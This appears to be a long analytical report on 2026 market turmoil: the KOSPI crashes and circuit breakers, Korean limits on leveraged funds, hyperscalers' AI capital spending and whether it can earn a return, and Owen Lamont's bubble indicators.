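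On July 29 SK Hynix reported that its profit had risen six-fold, but this was less than investors had hoped for. Its shares fell almost 20% before closing down 9.6%. The KOSPI fell as much as 12.6% and closed down 5.98%, after circuit breakers halted trading on two consecutive days for the first time in its history. Hunter, Wee and Lee reported in *South Korea $2 trillion stock rout breaks records* that brokers were closing out losing positions and that trading was light, which suggests that buyers had stayed away.

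Borrowed money probably mattered more here than on June 23. The Philadelphia semiconductor index had fallen only 2.23% the night before SK Hynix lost 14.65%, whereas in June the Korean companies and Micron fell by similar amounts. SK Hynix lost 23% over the two days, enough to force a sale in the margin-loan example. Frank Benzimra of Société Générale noted that the stocks with the most leverage were falling most. But those were also the stocks that CXMT threatened, so it is unclear how much of their decline came from leverage and how much from CXMT.

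Foreigners may still have done more of the selling. Outstanding loans to stock investors had shrunk by nearly 5 trillion won by July 24, according to Financial News' *The Aftermath of 62 Trillion Won in Margin Investing* (2026). Foreigners' net sales were about that large on July 28 alone.

On July 31 the KOSPI rose almost 18% to 6,595.45, a larger move than any of the year's crashes. Individual investors used the rebound to sell a record amount of shares, Lee and Cha reported in *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee* (2026). These investors had put about 78 trillion won into KOSPI shares in May and June, much of it near the top. Even with the rebound, the index fell 22% in July, its worst month since the global financial crisis.

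### Limits on leveraged funds

Regulators had allowed the new funds partly because Koreans were already buying similar ones in Hong Kong, where investors had weaker protection. On July 16 they suspended new listings and banned advertising, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026). They also raised the minimum deposit for buying the funds from 10 million to 30 million won (about $21,000), which must be held entirely in cash after a short transition, and added a third hour of compulsory training.

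The Financial Services Commission then brought the higher deposit for single-stock leveraged funds forward to July 31 (*FSC Announces Early Implementation of Strengthened Deposit Requirement for Single-Stock Leveraged Products*, 2026). The finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, apologised in parliament on July 29 for introducing the funds without enough thought, and the ministry proposed capping them at perhaps 20% of a person's investments. From August 19, new buyers also had to complete a mock trading session.

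These rules reduce the number of people who can buy the funds, but they don't change the daily selling after a fall. AMRO suggested spreading those trades over a longer period instead of making them all near the close. It also warned that strict rules could send investors back to Hong Kong.

No circuit breaker stopped KOSPI trading between July 29 and November 6. The new limits may have helped, but July's losses had also driven many of the heaviest borrowers out of the market, so the quieter months don't show that the limits worked.

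### Whether halts calm investors

A halt gives frightened investors time to think, potential buyers time to notice low prices, and borrowers time to find cash before their brokers sell their shares. But the prospect of a halt could also make a fall worse, because people who fear being unable to sell may rush to do so before the index has dropped 8%. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The closing prices don't support either view. On every day in the table, trading stopped when the KOSPI was down a little over 8%. The closing figure for March 9 comes from Financial News' *KOSPI holds the 5,200 level despite circuit breaker* (2026).

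| Date | Halt began | KOSPI at close | Direction after the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | – | −12.06% | Lower |
| March 9 | 10:31 a.m. | −5.96% | Higher |
| June 8 | 9:03 a.m. | −8.29% | Little changed |
| June 23 | 2:33 p.m. | −9.99% | Lower |
| June 26 | 12:10 p.m. | −5.81% | Higher |
| July 7 | 1:51 p.m. | nearly −5% | Higher |
| July 13 | 1:28 p.m. | −8.95% | Lower |
| July 28 | 10:14 a.m. | −10.84% | Lower |
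| July 29 | 12:31 p.m. | −5.98% | Higher |

The index closed higher than at the halt on four days, lower on four and about the same on one. It is doubtful that the July 29 halt was a success, because the KOSPI was down 12.6% at its lowest that day and so must have fallen further after trading resumed. None of the nine falls reached the 15% needed for a second halt.

There is little sign of a magnet effect on June 23 either. Futures were down 5% at 11:40 a.m., but the index took nearly three more hours to reach an 8% loss, which is slow if investors were rushing to sell before a halt. On June 8 the index was down more than 8% within minutes of the opening, but investors were responding to two days of news from abroad.

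Rebounds on later days are no better as evidence. Bloomingbit's *A 'promised rebound' within 30 days* reported in March that the KOSPI had on average recovered within 30 days of earlier halts, but that average covered only six halts. By July, the index no longer reliably rebounded on the next trading day, according to Financial News (2026). The exchange halts trading only on extreme days, when prices often bounce back anyway, and nobody can know how the same day would have gone without a halt. South Korea's experience gives no good reason to think that halts prevent crashes and little reason to think that they cause them.

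### November and December

The tenth halt came at 9:03 a.m. on November 6. Investors feared that the Democrats' win in the US midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Sidecars followed on two consecutive trading days later in the month.

The KOSPI then rose for six straight days, to 5,518.27 on December 3. One reason was a government-backed fund to buy shares in an emergency, which Lee (2026) described in *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment*. Officials had planned a fund of around 10 trillion won and were expected to enlarge it, perhaps to 20 trillion. Foreign investors had sold a net 4 to 6 trillion won of shares on each of the worst days, so the original 10 trillion would have offset about two such days of selling.

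By the time of the rally, foreigners had switched to buying and individuals to selling, with individuals selling a net 2.4 trillion won on December 3 alone, according to *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500* (Lee, 2026). The next day, both groups sold, and the index fell 5.01% after the report that OpenAI's revenue was below target.

Customers kept buying Korean chips throughout. Semiconductor exports in November were 264.9% higher than a year earlier and made up more than half of the country's total exports. But on December 4, Samsung's shares were 39% below their June 23 close, and SK Hynix's were 51% below. The export figures include higher prices as well as larger shipments, so they partly reflect the shortage that investors expected to end.

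## Whether the largest cloud companies earn enough on their AI spending

Much of the demand for South Korea's chip exports came from companies building data centres. As of June 2026, the hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) planned to make up to $720 billion in capital investments that year, mostly in AI data centres. Alphabet alone planned to spend up to $190 billion, which ABC News noted was more than Walt Disney's market value.

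### Spending plans

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) collected the companies' plans for 2026 in January, July and October. The June column adds the plans in force during the sell-offs. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| | January | June | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | 200 | about 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Meta | 115–135 | up to 145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
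| Microsoft | over 140 | about 185 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | up to 720 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's June figure is the $720 billion total minus the other three companies' figures. It is probably a little too high, because Fitzgerald put Microsoft's plan at $175 billion in July, when the company reportedly left that plan unchanged.

Other totals for the same companies range from CoStar's $680 billion to the $725 billion in Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026). The lower figure may use the bottom of each company's range. In July the data company FactSet estimated nearly $800 billion, but EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) explains that the estimate included customer prepayments and finance leases, which are long rentals that resemble purchases.

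### From spare cash to shares and bonds

The four companies at first paid for the building out of their own cash. Free cash flow measures how much of it is left:

free cash flow = cash from operations − capital spending.

Alphabet's free cash flow went from positive to negative during 2026. The first two rows below come from Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) and Search Engine Journal. In the third, cash from operations is calculated from the other two numbers, which Fitzgerald reported.

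| Quarter of 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Second | $39.1 billion | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Third | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |

Higher capital spending explains most of the change, but Alphabet's cash from operations was also lower in the second and third quarters than in the first. Some of this decline does not indicate poor returns on its AI investments. Alphabet had begun selling its own AI processors, called TPUs, for use in customers' data centres, and its inventory quadrupled to $10 billion by the end of June, according to Tom's Hardware. It also paid a fine to the European Commission in the third quarter.

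The four companies together had $62.4 billion of free cash flow over the 12 months to September, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter alone, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow.

The largest cloud companies increasingly raised money from investors. Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in the US and Europe in March. Alphabet announced in early June that it would raise $80 billion by selling shares. It had raised $49.6 billion from ordinary and preferred shares by the end of the second quarter, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), and another $40 billion offering was pending in July. Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026) reported that the company had also stopped buying back its shares. Meta issued $24.9 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter and bought back no shares, compared with more than $10 billion a year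 earlier, according to Fortune (2026).

None of this means the companies were running out of money. Alphabet had $126.8 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March, so it could have paid for most of a year's building without selling shares. The value it lost on June 22 implies that the new shares were worth less than 2% of the company. *Stocks Rise on Big Amazon Earnings Beat* (Venema, 2026) reported that government bond yields were at their highest since 2007 by July 31. Even so, interest is a small cost compared with the equipment itself.

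Some investors worry more about what the companies have promised to spend. By the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations that included leases yet to begin. Some of this is for energy and inventory, and the payments are spread over several years. But a company that has signed such contracts cannot simply stop spending if AI revenue disappoints. According to *AI is forcing Big Tech to do something it's never done* (Roytburg, 2026), Alphabet's commitments in July included about $51 billion of backstops for other companies' data centres, which are promises to pay if those companies can't. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson said he disliked the term "backstop" because he associated it with Enron, the energy company that hid its debts and collapsed in 2001.

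According to The Next Web's *The AI bubble didn’t pop. It sent the bill*, Sriram Reddy of the hedge fund Man Group warned in June of "significant overreach" in AI, and the firm thought AI-related bonds could approach a fifth of all new bonds. If the projects funded by those bonds fail, people who never bought AI shares would also lose money.

### Depreciation and the life of a chip

Much of the spending doesn't reduce profit at first, because the buyer spreads the cost over the equipment's expected useful life. The amount it subtracts from profit each year is called depreciation. For $60 billion of servers, depreciation is $10 billion a year if they are expected to last six years, or $20 billion a year if they are expected to last three.

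Alphabet's accounts generally use six years for servers and networking equipment and between seven and 40 years for data centres. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure was for the first kind and 35% for the second. Suppose it spends $200 billion in 2026 in those proportions, and its data centres last 20 years on average. The depreciation in a full year is then

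$130 billion / 6 + $70 billion / 20 = $25 billion.

So the company pays $200 billion in cash but subtracts only about $25 billion of it from profit each year. This is how Alphabet could report an operating profit of $40.8 billion for the second quarter and still run short of cash. The charges also grow, because each year's purchases add new charges to those from earlier years. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, has warned investors that rising depreciation will continue to hold down profits.

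If the servers are useful for only three years, the $25 billion rises to about $47 billion. Changing their assumed lifespan in the accounts doesn't move any cash, so an optimistic assumption can raise reported profits for a while without making the company richer. The servers' value to shareholders depends on how long customers will pay to use the chips.

A chip can stop being profitable long before it breaks. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that its newest processor for running AI models offered 80% better performance per dollar than the one before it. If anyone can buy such a processor, the owner of an older one has to cut its rental price to about 56% (1/1.8) of what it was to offer the same performance per dollar, ignoring electricity costs. During a shortage, though, customers rent whatever they can get, and old chips keep most of their value. A chip's useful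 life therefore depends on how long the shortage lasts as well as how quickly the technology improves. Amazon was less optimistic than Alphabet. In 2025 it cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly.

### What $720 billion has to earn

To be worth making, an investment has to return the original money and also pay for the time it was tied up. If it costs P, lasts n years and has to earn a yearly return of r, it must bring in

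yearly cash = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

To recover $720 billion over five years and earn a 10% annual return, the companies would need about $190 billion a year in income after electricity, staff and other running costs. Recovering the $720 billion alone would take $144 billion a year. The table shows how the required income changes with these assumptions.

| Useful life | 5% return | 10% return | 15% return |
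|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $264 billion | $290 billion | $315 billion |
| 5 years | $166 billion | $190 billion | $215 billion |
| 10 years | $93 billion | $117 billion | $143 billion |

The life of the equipment matters more than the required return. Shortening the equipment's life from five years to three adds $100 billion a year to what the companies need to earn, while raising the required return from 10% to 15% adds $25 billion.

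Five years is too short a lifespan to assume for everything the companies buy. If all four split their spending as Alphabet does, with 65% going to equipment that lasts six years and 35% to buildings that last 20, they would need about $137 billion a year at first. Some of the spending is also unrelated to AI. Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was $78.7 billion, of which $51.1 billion was for its cloud business, AWS, and the rest was for other businesses, such as shopping and delivery.

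Other simplifications make the sum too low. It leaves out taxes and assumes the equipment earns its full income from the first day, although many data centres take years to build and fill. It also covers only what the companies spent in 2026, when they must also recover the cost of chips bought in 2024 and 2025.

The $190 billion a year is cash left after running costs, so the companies need much more than that in extra sales. If half of each dollar of sales is left after those costs, they need $380 billion. The half is a guess, but some adjustment like this is necessary before comparing the $190 billion with what customers pay.

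### Cloud growth and the money from customers

Cloud revenue is the clearest sign that the AI spending is producing income. Google Cloud, Alphabet's cloud business, grew 48% in the last quarter of 2025, 63% in the first quarter of 2026, 82% in the second and 103% in the third. That growth is remarkable for a business of its size, which had sales of $24.8 billion in the second quarter, according to S&P Global (2026). EconoTimes' *Stocks Rise Ahead of Big Tech Results* (2026) and earlier reports show that revenue from Microsoft's Azure grew 43% in the second quarter of 2026 and 48% in the third.

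Google Cloud became more profitable as it grew. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs and depreciation, rose from 17.8% in early 2025 to 32.9% a year later and 35.6% in the second quarter of 2026. This is evidence against the common view that AI computing brings in sales but little profit.

Cloud companies also report a backlog, the value of contracts for services they have yet to deliver. S&P Global (2025) gives backlogs for September 2025 of $200 billion at AWS and $155 billion at Google Cloud, and a related figure of $392 billion for Microsoft as a whole. Google Cloud's backlog had reached $462 billion by March 2026. Alphabet expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within two years, or about $116 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's sales were running at $80 billion a year, so existing contracts alone implied considerable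 growth.

The cloud companies will collect the revenue in their backlogs only if the customers who signed the contracts can pay. Some of the largest buyers of computing are AI developers that depend on outside investors, including the cloud companies themselves. Eventually the money has to come from people and businesses that pay for AI. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 essay *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales times 12, so it can be far above what a growing company took in over the past year. Luria estimated that consumers and businesses were spending $120 billion a year on AI, up from zero two years earlier. The zero is an exaggeration, since ChatGPT had paying subscribers by 2023, but the figure was certainly tiny.

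These sums cannot be added to the cloud companies' AI revenue without counting some money twice. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100, and Anthropic pays $60 of it to Amazon for computing. Together the two companies report $160 of revenue, but the law firm paid only $100. If Amazon then spends $40 on Nvidia chips, the three companies report $200 of revenue from the same $100.

Investments between the companies make their AI earnings harder to judge. If Amazon invests $50 in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's computers, Amazon reports $50 of revenue with no outside customer. Amazon also receives a stake in Anthropic, which may prove valuable. Such stakes produced 69% of Alphabet's record profit in the second quarter. But Amazon's revenue from Anthropic would stop if Amazon and other investors stopped funding Anthropic.

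Luria worried about these ties and said the "ecosystem is propping itself up". He still refused to call the boom circular, because the $120 billion came from people and companies buying AI for their own use. He seems right that this demand is real, but the figure doesn't show how much of the cloud companies' growth comes from that demand.

Even if all $120 billion went to the four companies, it would fall well short of the $380 billion in the example. But the companies will earn most of the money from their 2026 equipment between 2027 and 2031, and customers' spending on AI had grown from almost nothing in about two years. That spending would have to roughly triple to match the example, and then stay at that level. Cloud companies also earn money from AI that the $120 billion may not include, for example when better AI models help Google and Meta choose which advertisements to show.

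Alphabet's case looks stronger than that of the companies combined. Luria expected it to earn between $15 billion and $20 billion in 2026 directly from its computing investments. By the same formula, its $200 billion plan needs to produce $53 billion a year. The comparison is harsh because much of the equipment was not yet running and Luria's figure excludes AI's contribution to Search. But it gives an idea of how much growth Alphabet is already counting on.

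### The MIT study and its 95%

Sceptics often cite a finding that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

The figure refers to AI tools built or adapted for particular tasks within a company. About 60% of the organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use and seen a marked, lasting gain in productivity or profit. The other 95% include many that never ran a pilot. About a quarter of those that did run one succeeded, which is not a bad rate for new business software.

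General tools such as ChatGPT did better. Nearly 40% of organisations reported that they had deployed them. In more than 90% of companies, workers regularly used their own AI tools, and most of the benefit from that use would not appear in a company's accounts.

The study also measured returns for companies that buy AI, while the dispute in June 2026 was about companies that build data centres. The two are connected because customers who see no benefit eventually cancel. But cloud revenue growth accelerated for more than a year after the study came out, so the study is poor evidence about returns in 2026. The 5% figure also calls for caution because the sample was small and not random.

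### The case for overspending

James Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, has made the best-known case against the spending. In Goldman's June 2024 report *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, he argued that earlier technologies succeeded by replacing something expensive with something cheap. Amazon, for example, could undercut bookshops because it didn't have to pay for shops. He saw AI as an expensive way to do fairly cheap work, and he doubted that its costs would fall far enough, partly because Nvidia had so little competition.

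Two years later Covello thought the situation had become worse. Companies invest to make money, he said, and "we've gotten further away from that over the last couple years" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*). Measured by cash, he is right, since free cash flow at the four companies fell 70% in the year to September. But free cash flow always falls when a company spends on construction faster than it collects revenue, whether the project is good or bad. If AI computing were a poor business, one would expect Google Cloud's margin to shrink as depreciation grew, but so far it has risen.

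Costs have also fallen more than Covello expected in 2024. Pichai said Google had cut the cost of its main AI responses in Search by more than 30% since it moved them to the Gemini 3 models. Meta expects to run Muse, its own AI model, more than ten times as efficiently within a year. Its explanation to investors implies that Muse doesn't yet make a profit, so Meta needs this improvement.

Lower computing costs can also reduce revenue for owners of data centres. If the computing behind an answer costs a tenth as much and competition forces companies to pass on all of the saving, customers have to ask for ten times as many answers to keep revenue where it was. Dhaval Joshi, who expected chip makers' margins to collapse, told Lichtenberg that competition in AI might be so intense that "the winner is just the general consumer". In the two other outcomes Joshi thought possible, a few companies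 keep the profits, as Google did in search, or highly skilled individuals do by using AI in place of their staff.

Competition can lead even careful companies to build too much. Suppose four companies must each spend $100 billion to compete for a business worth $300 billion, and only one can win it. Together they would lose $100 billion. But if each thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, it expects an average return of $120 billion on its $100 billion, so it goes ahead. Those estimates can't all be right, because they add up to 160%. ABC News reported the same worry in June, that the race to expand could lead to oversupply.

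### The case for building

The strongest evidence on the other side is that the cloud companies were turning customers away. Pichai said in April that Google Cloud's revenue would have been higher if it could have met demand. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, was still describing a shortage in October. Executives have a reason to talk up demand, but the growth figures support their claims. A company with idle data centres could hardly double its cloud revenue in a year.

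However, Hood and Pichai's evidence is about the present. As with memory chips, a shortage in 2026 doesn't show that the equipment will be fully used in 2029, and it can lead customers to sign contracts for more capacity than they need.

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, has called the spending a "rational gamble" and compared it with drilling for oil. An oil company can still profit when most of its wells are dry if one is big enough. On this view, a company may be right to build even if it will probably have too much capacity, because having too little would cost more. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, gave a version of this argument in October. He agreed that it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but said that Amazon would miss the opportunity if it waited and that it could afford the spending.

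If people start asking chatbots the questions they used to type into Google, Alphabet will lose advertising revenue. It faces this risk whether or not it builds data centres, so some of its AI spending protects existing profits instead of adding new ones. That spending can be sensible, but its return is almost impossible to measure because nobody can observe how much Alphabet would have lost without it.

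### July: Microsoft and Amazon soar, Alphabet and Meta fall

On July 22, Alphabet became the first of the largest cloud companies to report second-quarter results after the June sell-offs. Google Cloud's revenue was 10% above analysts' expectations, and its operating profit was 26% above. But Alphabet raised its spending plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, when Wall Street expected $187.1 billion, according to Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* (2026). It also reported its first negative free cash flow as a public company. Its shares fell nearly 7% the next day.

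At least six firms cut their price targets for Alphabet. Luria also cut his, but thought the market was overreacting. He had objected to the share price earlier in the year, when it was near $400 and investors were treating Alphabet as the only winner in AI. He thought the shares, at around $320, were priced as if Alphabet were one of several winners. Morningstar's *Alphabet earnings* said investors should look at the "real returns" from its cloud and advertising businesses.

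A week later Microsoft reported its fastest Azure growth since early 2022 and kept its spending plan for the year. Its shares closed 16% higher on July 30, adding about $450 billion to its market value, the largest one-day gain ever for any company, according to Wallstreetcn's *微软市值单日大增4500亿美元，创个股历史之最*, which cites Bloomberg. Meta fell 8% the same day, its eleventh decline in a row. It had raised the lower end of its spending range, and it had no large cloud business that could rent out computers it didn't need.

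On July 31 Amazon's shares rose 15% after strong results, even though it had raised its spending plan by $20 billion, a larger increase than Alphabet's. Higher spending alone therefore doesn't explain how investors reacted. They seem to have wanted proof that customers would pay for the new capacity. That explanation fits Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but it fits Alphabet poorly because Google Cloud was growing almost twice as fast as Azure.

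### October: Alphabet's worst day

By the third quarter, the four companies' capital spending had reached $210 billion, 84% more than a year before. Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled. Alphabet did not change its 2026 plan this time, but its shares fell almost 13% on October 29, losing about $500 billion of market value. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that it was the worst day in the company's history.

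Search was the main reason. Its revenue grew 12%, after growing 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second, and analysts had expected 15%. Investors feared that AI was taking business away from Google's most profitable product. If so, part of the new AI revenue replaces old search revenue, and the return on the data centres is lower than it appears from the cloud figures. One weak quarter can't establish that, because advertising also depends on the economy, and Amazon's advertising business missed expectations in the same quarter.

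Amazon's shares fell about 7% in evening trading that Thursday, after its revenue and profit missed expectations. Microsoft's shares had risen about 4% the evening before. Amazon's free cash flow over the past 12 months was −$42.4 billion, compared with $14.8 billion a year earlier. The table compares the two rounds of results, using Google Cloud's growth for Alphabet and Azure's for Microsoft.

| | Cloud growth | Change to 2026 spending plan | Share price |
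|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, July | 82% | Up $15 billion | −7% |
| Microsoft, July | 43% | None | +16% |
| Meta, July | – | Lower end raised | −8% |
| Amazon, July | – | Up $20 billion | +15% |
| Alphabet, October | 103% | None | −13% |
| Microsoft, October | 48% | Down $5 billion | +4% (evening) |
| Amazon, October | – | None | −7% (evening) |

Share prices were a poor guide to whether the spending was paying off. Alphabet had the faster cloud growth both times, but its shares fell both times. Broadcom's shares also fell sharply in June, after a quarter in which its AI business did extremely well.

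Hood blamed Microsoft's lower spending on late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies, not on weaker demand. Such delays make it harder to check Joshi's forecast that AI capital spending would peak in late 2026 or the first half of 2027, because a fall caused by delays would at first look much like the start of a slump.

The companies expected to spend more. Jassy said Amazon would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double its sales. Fitzgerald thought the four companies would probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. To earn a 10% return over five years, that spending would have to bring in $264 billion a year, on top of the $190 billion a year needed for 2026 spending. Much of that money would have to come from AI developers such as OpenAI, which was missing its revenue target by early December.

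## Owen Lamont: from "no bubble" to "season of chaos"

A week after the June 5 sell-off, Lichtenberg wrote in Fortune that Owen Lamont, one of the few economists to have denied outright that there was a bubble, was now "sounding the alarm". Lamont, who had compared AI spending with drilling for oil, is a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and writes a blog for the firm called Owenomics. He previously taught finance at Chicago, Harvard, Yale and Princeton. His views are easier to check than most in this debate because in 2024 he published a list of the signs of a bubble he looks for.

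### Four signs of a bubble

Lamont calls his signs of a bubble the Four Horsemen of the Bubble Apocalypse. He set them out in March 2024, in *No we are not in a bubble yet*, and repeated them almost word for word in January 2026, in *We are Not in an AI Bubble*. The last two columns give his assessments, from interviews with Fortune.

| Sign | Lamont's question | Early 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
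| Overvaluation | Are prices unreasonably high by historical norms and expert opinion? | Yes | Yes |
| Bubble beliefs | Do unusually many people say prices are too high but likely to rise further? | Yes | Yes |
| Equity issuance | Are companies selling unusually many new shares and buying back unusually few? | No | Yes |
| Inflows | Are unusually many new investors entering the market? | Yes | Yes |

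Lamont told Fortune (2026) that in a bubble, people own assets that they themselves believe are overvalued. That is close to defining a bubble by resale, since the main reason to own something overpriced is the hope of selling it for even more. An investor who buys Micron because it looks cheap is optimistic but doesn't have bubble beliefs, which would mean thinking Micron is overpriced and buying it anyway.

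Lamont had grown wary of the market before 2026. In March 2024 he thought it was "not even close" to a bubble. By July, in *Getting bubbly* (2024), he thought it was getting close, and by November, in *Bubble beliefs*, that it was close, because many investors now held bubble beliefs.

### A trillion dollars of buybacks

Lamont trusts equity issuance more than the other signs. Executives usually know more about their company than outside investors do, so they can sell new shares when the price is too high and buy shares back when it is too low.

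Suppose a company has 100 shares that are worth $100 each but trade at $150. If it sells 20 new shares at $150, it takes in $3,000 and is then worth $13,000, or about $108 a share. The old shareholders gain 8% and the new ones lose 28%. In *Bubble Watch, Part 1*, Lamont wrote that if he could use only one signal to predict long-term returns, he would pick issuance. He also told Fortune that issuance was the one thing found in bubbles as far back as the South Sea Bubble of 1720.

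In late 2025 companies seemed to be doing the opposite. Lamont wrote in *Bubble Watch, Part 2* that they had bought back about $1 trillion of their own shares in a year, which he called "a trillion reasons" to believe there was no bubble, at least not yet. Initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public, were also scarce. In *Waiting for the IPO wave* he counted 90 in the US in 2025, compared with an average of 200 a year since 1980 and 311 in 2021.

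The trillion dollars in buybacks was weaker evidence than it looked. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* that, by Lamont's later count, US companies bought back a net $69 billion in the 12 months to November 2025, down from $397 billion the year before. The trillion was probably what companies spent on their own shares before subtracting the new shares they sold. Lamont's later method also counts each newly listed company at its full market value, which put the IPOs of 2025 at about $400 billion. By that count, new shares had nearly offset buybacks when he cited buybacks as his best evidence.

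### Forecasts of 20% profit growth

Lamont published his first post of June, *A pessimistic take on optimistic growth forecasts*, on June 3, the evening Broadcom reported its results. In it, he considered the most common defence of high share prices, that profits would soon grow enough to justify them. Analysts expected profits at S&P 500 companies to grow by 20.2% a year over the next three to five years. The highest such forecast during the dot-com boom was 18.6%, in 2000.

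Since 1985, analysts have forecast profit growth of 13% a year on average, but profits have grown about 7% a year. Profits would be 2.5 times as large after five years if they grew 20.2% a year. If they grew 7% a year, they would be only 1.4 times as large, which is 44% less than investors had counted on.

Investors may already allow for this habit, though. If analysts' forecasts were too high by the usual six percentage points, profits would still grow by about 14% a year, twice the average since 1985. Lamont's argument works only if high forecasts are less reliable than usual. For this he relied on a 2024 study by Bordalo, Gennaioli, La Porta and Shleifer, who compared long-term forecasts with later profits and share returns. They found that good news makes investors too optimistic about long-term growth, which pushes up prices. Profits then disappoint and returns are low. The pattern holds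 for individual shares and for the whole market.

For the whole market, however, the previous record was set in 2000, so there is only one earlier case of such high forecasts to learn from. Lamont also noted that relatively few analysts still publish long-term forecasts.

Lamont took analysts' rising profit forecasts as a warning, but Ed Yardeni of Yardeni Research, whose figures Lamont used, took them as a reason for higher prices. In May Yardeni raised his target for the S&P 500 and called the rally an "earnings-led meltup", because he had never seen analysts raise their forecasts so quickly. He was a little less optimistic than the analysts himself.

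The disagreement is partly about whether profit forecasts drive share prices or follow them. Korean shares had tripled in a year, but their forward P/E had fallen because profit forecasts rose even faster. Analysts may have learned of strong demand for chips and raised their forecasts, which then lifted prices. Or prices may have risen first, and analysts raised their forecasts to match. Micron's results in June and Samsung's in July support the first account, at least for near-term profits, but the accuracy of long-term forecasts depends on what the companies earn in 2030.

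Lamont offered a counterexample to his own argument. In 2016 he thought Tesla was absurdly overvalued and told his students at Harvard that investors were being stupid. Tesla then grew so fast over five years that its 2016 price looked justified. He had also published research in 1996 arguing that the US market was overvalued. He may have been right about value, but the S&P 500 doubled and the Nasdaq tripled over the next few years, and anyone who sold shares on his advice missed those gains.

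### Return dispersion

The phrase "season of chaos" comes from Lamont's next post, *The whirlwind is upon us* (2026), which he published shortly before SpaceX began trading on June 12. It is about return dispersion, or how far the returns of individual shares differ from one another in the same period. Lamont measured it for the MSCI All Country World Index, which covers shares in both rich and emerging economies. If wᵢ is a share's weight in the index at the start of the month and Rᵢ its return during the month, the return of the whole index is

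Rₘ = Σ wᵢRᵢ

and dispersion is the weighted standard deviation around it:

dispersion = √( Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Rₘ)² ).

Take an index of three shares. The largest makes up 60% of it and rises 5%. The other two make up 20% each, and one rises 30% while the other falls 20%. The index rises 5%, because 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 5. The largest share matches the index and the other two each miss it by 25 percentage points, so

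dispersion = √( 0.2 × 25² + 0.2 × 25² ) = √250 = 15.8%.

If all three shares had risen 5%, the index would have gained just as much and dispersion would have been zero.

Dispersion in April and May 2026 was about twice the average and higher than in any other month from January 1995 to May 2026.

| Month | Dispersion |
|---|---|
| December 1999 | 18.2% |
| February 2000 | 15.9% |
| May 2026 | 15.6% |
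| April 2026 | 15.0% |
| April 2009 | 14.8% |
| Average since 1995 | 7.6% |

April 2009 doesn't fit the idea that dispersion signals a bubble. Share prices were starting to recover from the financial crisis, and it was an excellent time to buy.

Two memory makers account for much of the May reading. Micron gained 87.8% and SK Hynix 78.6%. Together they made up 1.1% of the index at the start of the month but produced 0.9 percentage points of its 5.2% return, or about 17%. Lamont examined more than 800,000 monthly returns of shares with weights of 1% or less. Micron's contribution to the index in May was the largest among them, and SK Hynix's was the fourth largest.

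In the same formula, Micron and SK Hynix contribute about 68 of the squared dispersion of about 243 (15.6²), or a little over a quarter. Without them, dispersion would have been around 13%, still far above average, so the differences between winners and losers were unusually large in the rest of the market too.

Lamont worried that fund managers might make such moves worse. A manager who held neither Micron nor SK Hynix fell 0.9 percentage points behind the index in a single month. To avoid falling further behind, that manager might buy both stocks, whether or not the shares seemed worth the price. Such buying would push up their prices and put more pressure on the managers who still didn't own them.

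High dispersion can also be harmless. On November 9, 2020, news of a successful COVID vaccine sent Disney up and Netflix down, and dispersion was extreme. Investors were responding sensibly to real news, and in the following months the winners kept rising and the losers kept falling. In December 1999, by contrast, investors were speculating, and the gains later reversed. Lamont proposed judging the spring of 2026 by what happened next, since the moves should reverse if they came from speculation and continue if they came from news about profits.

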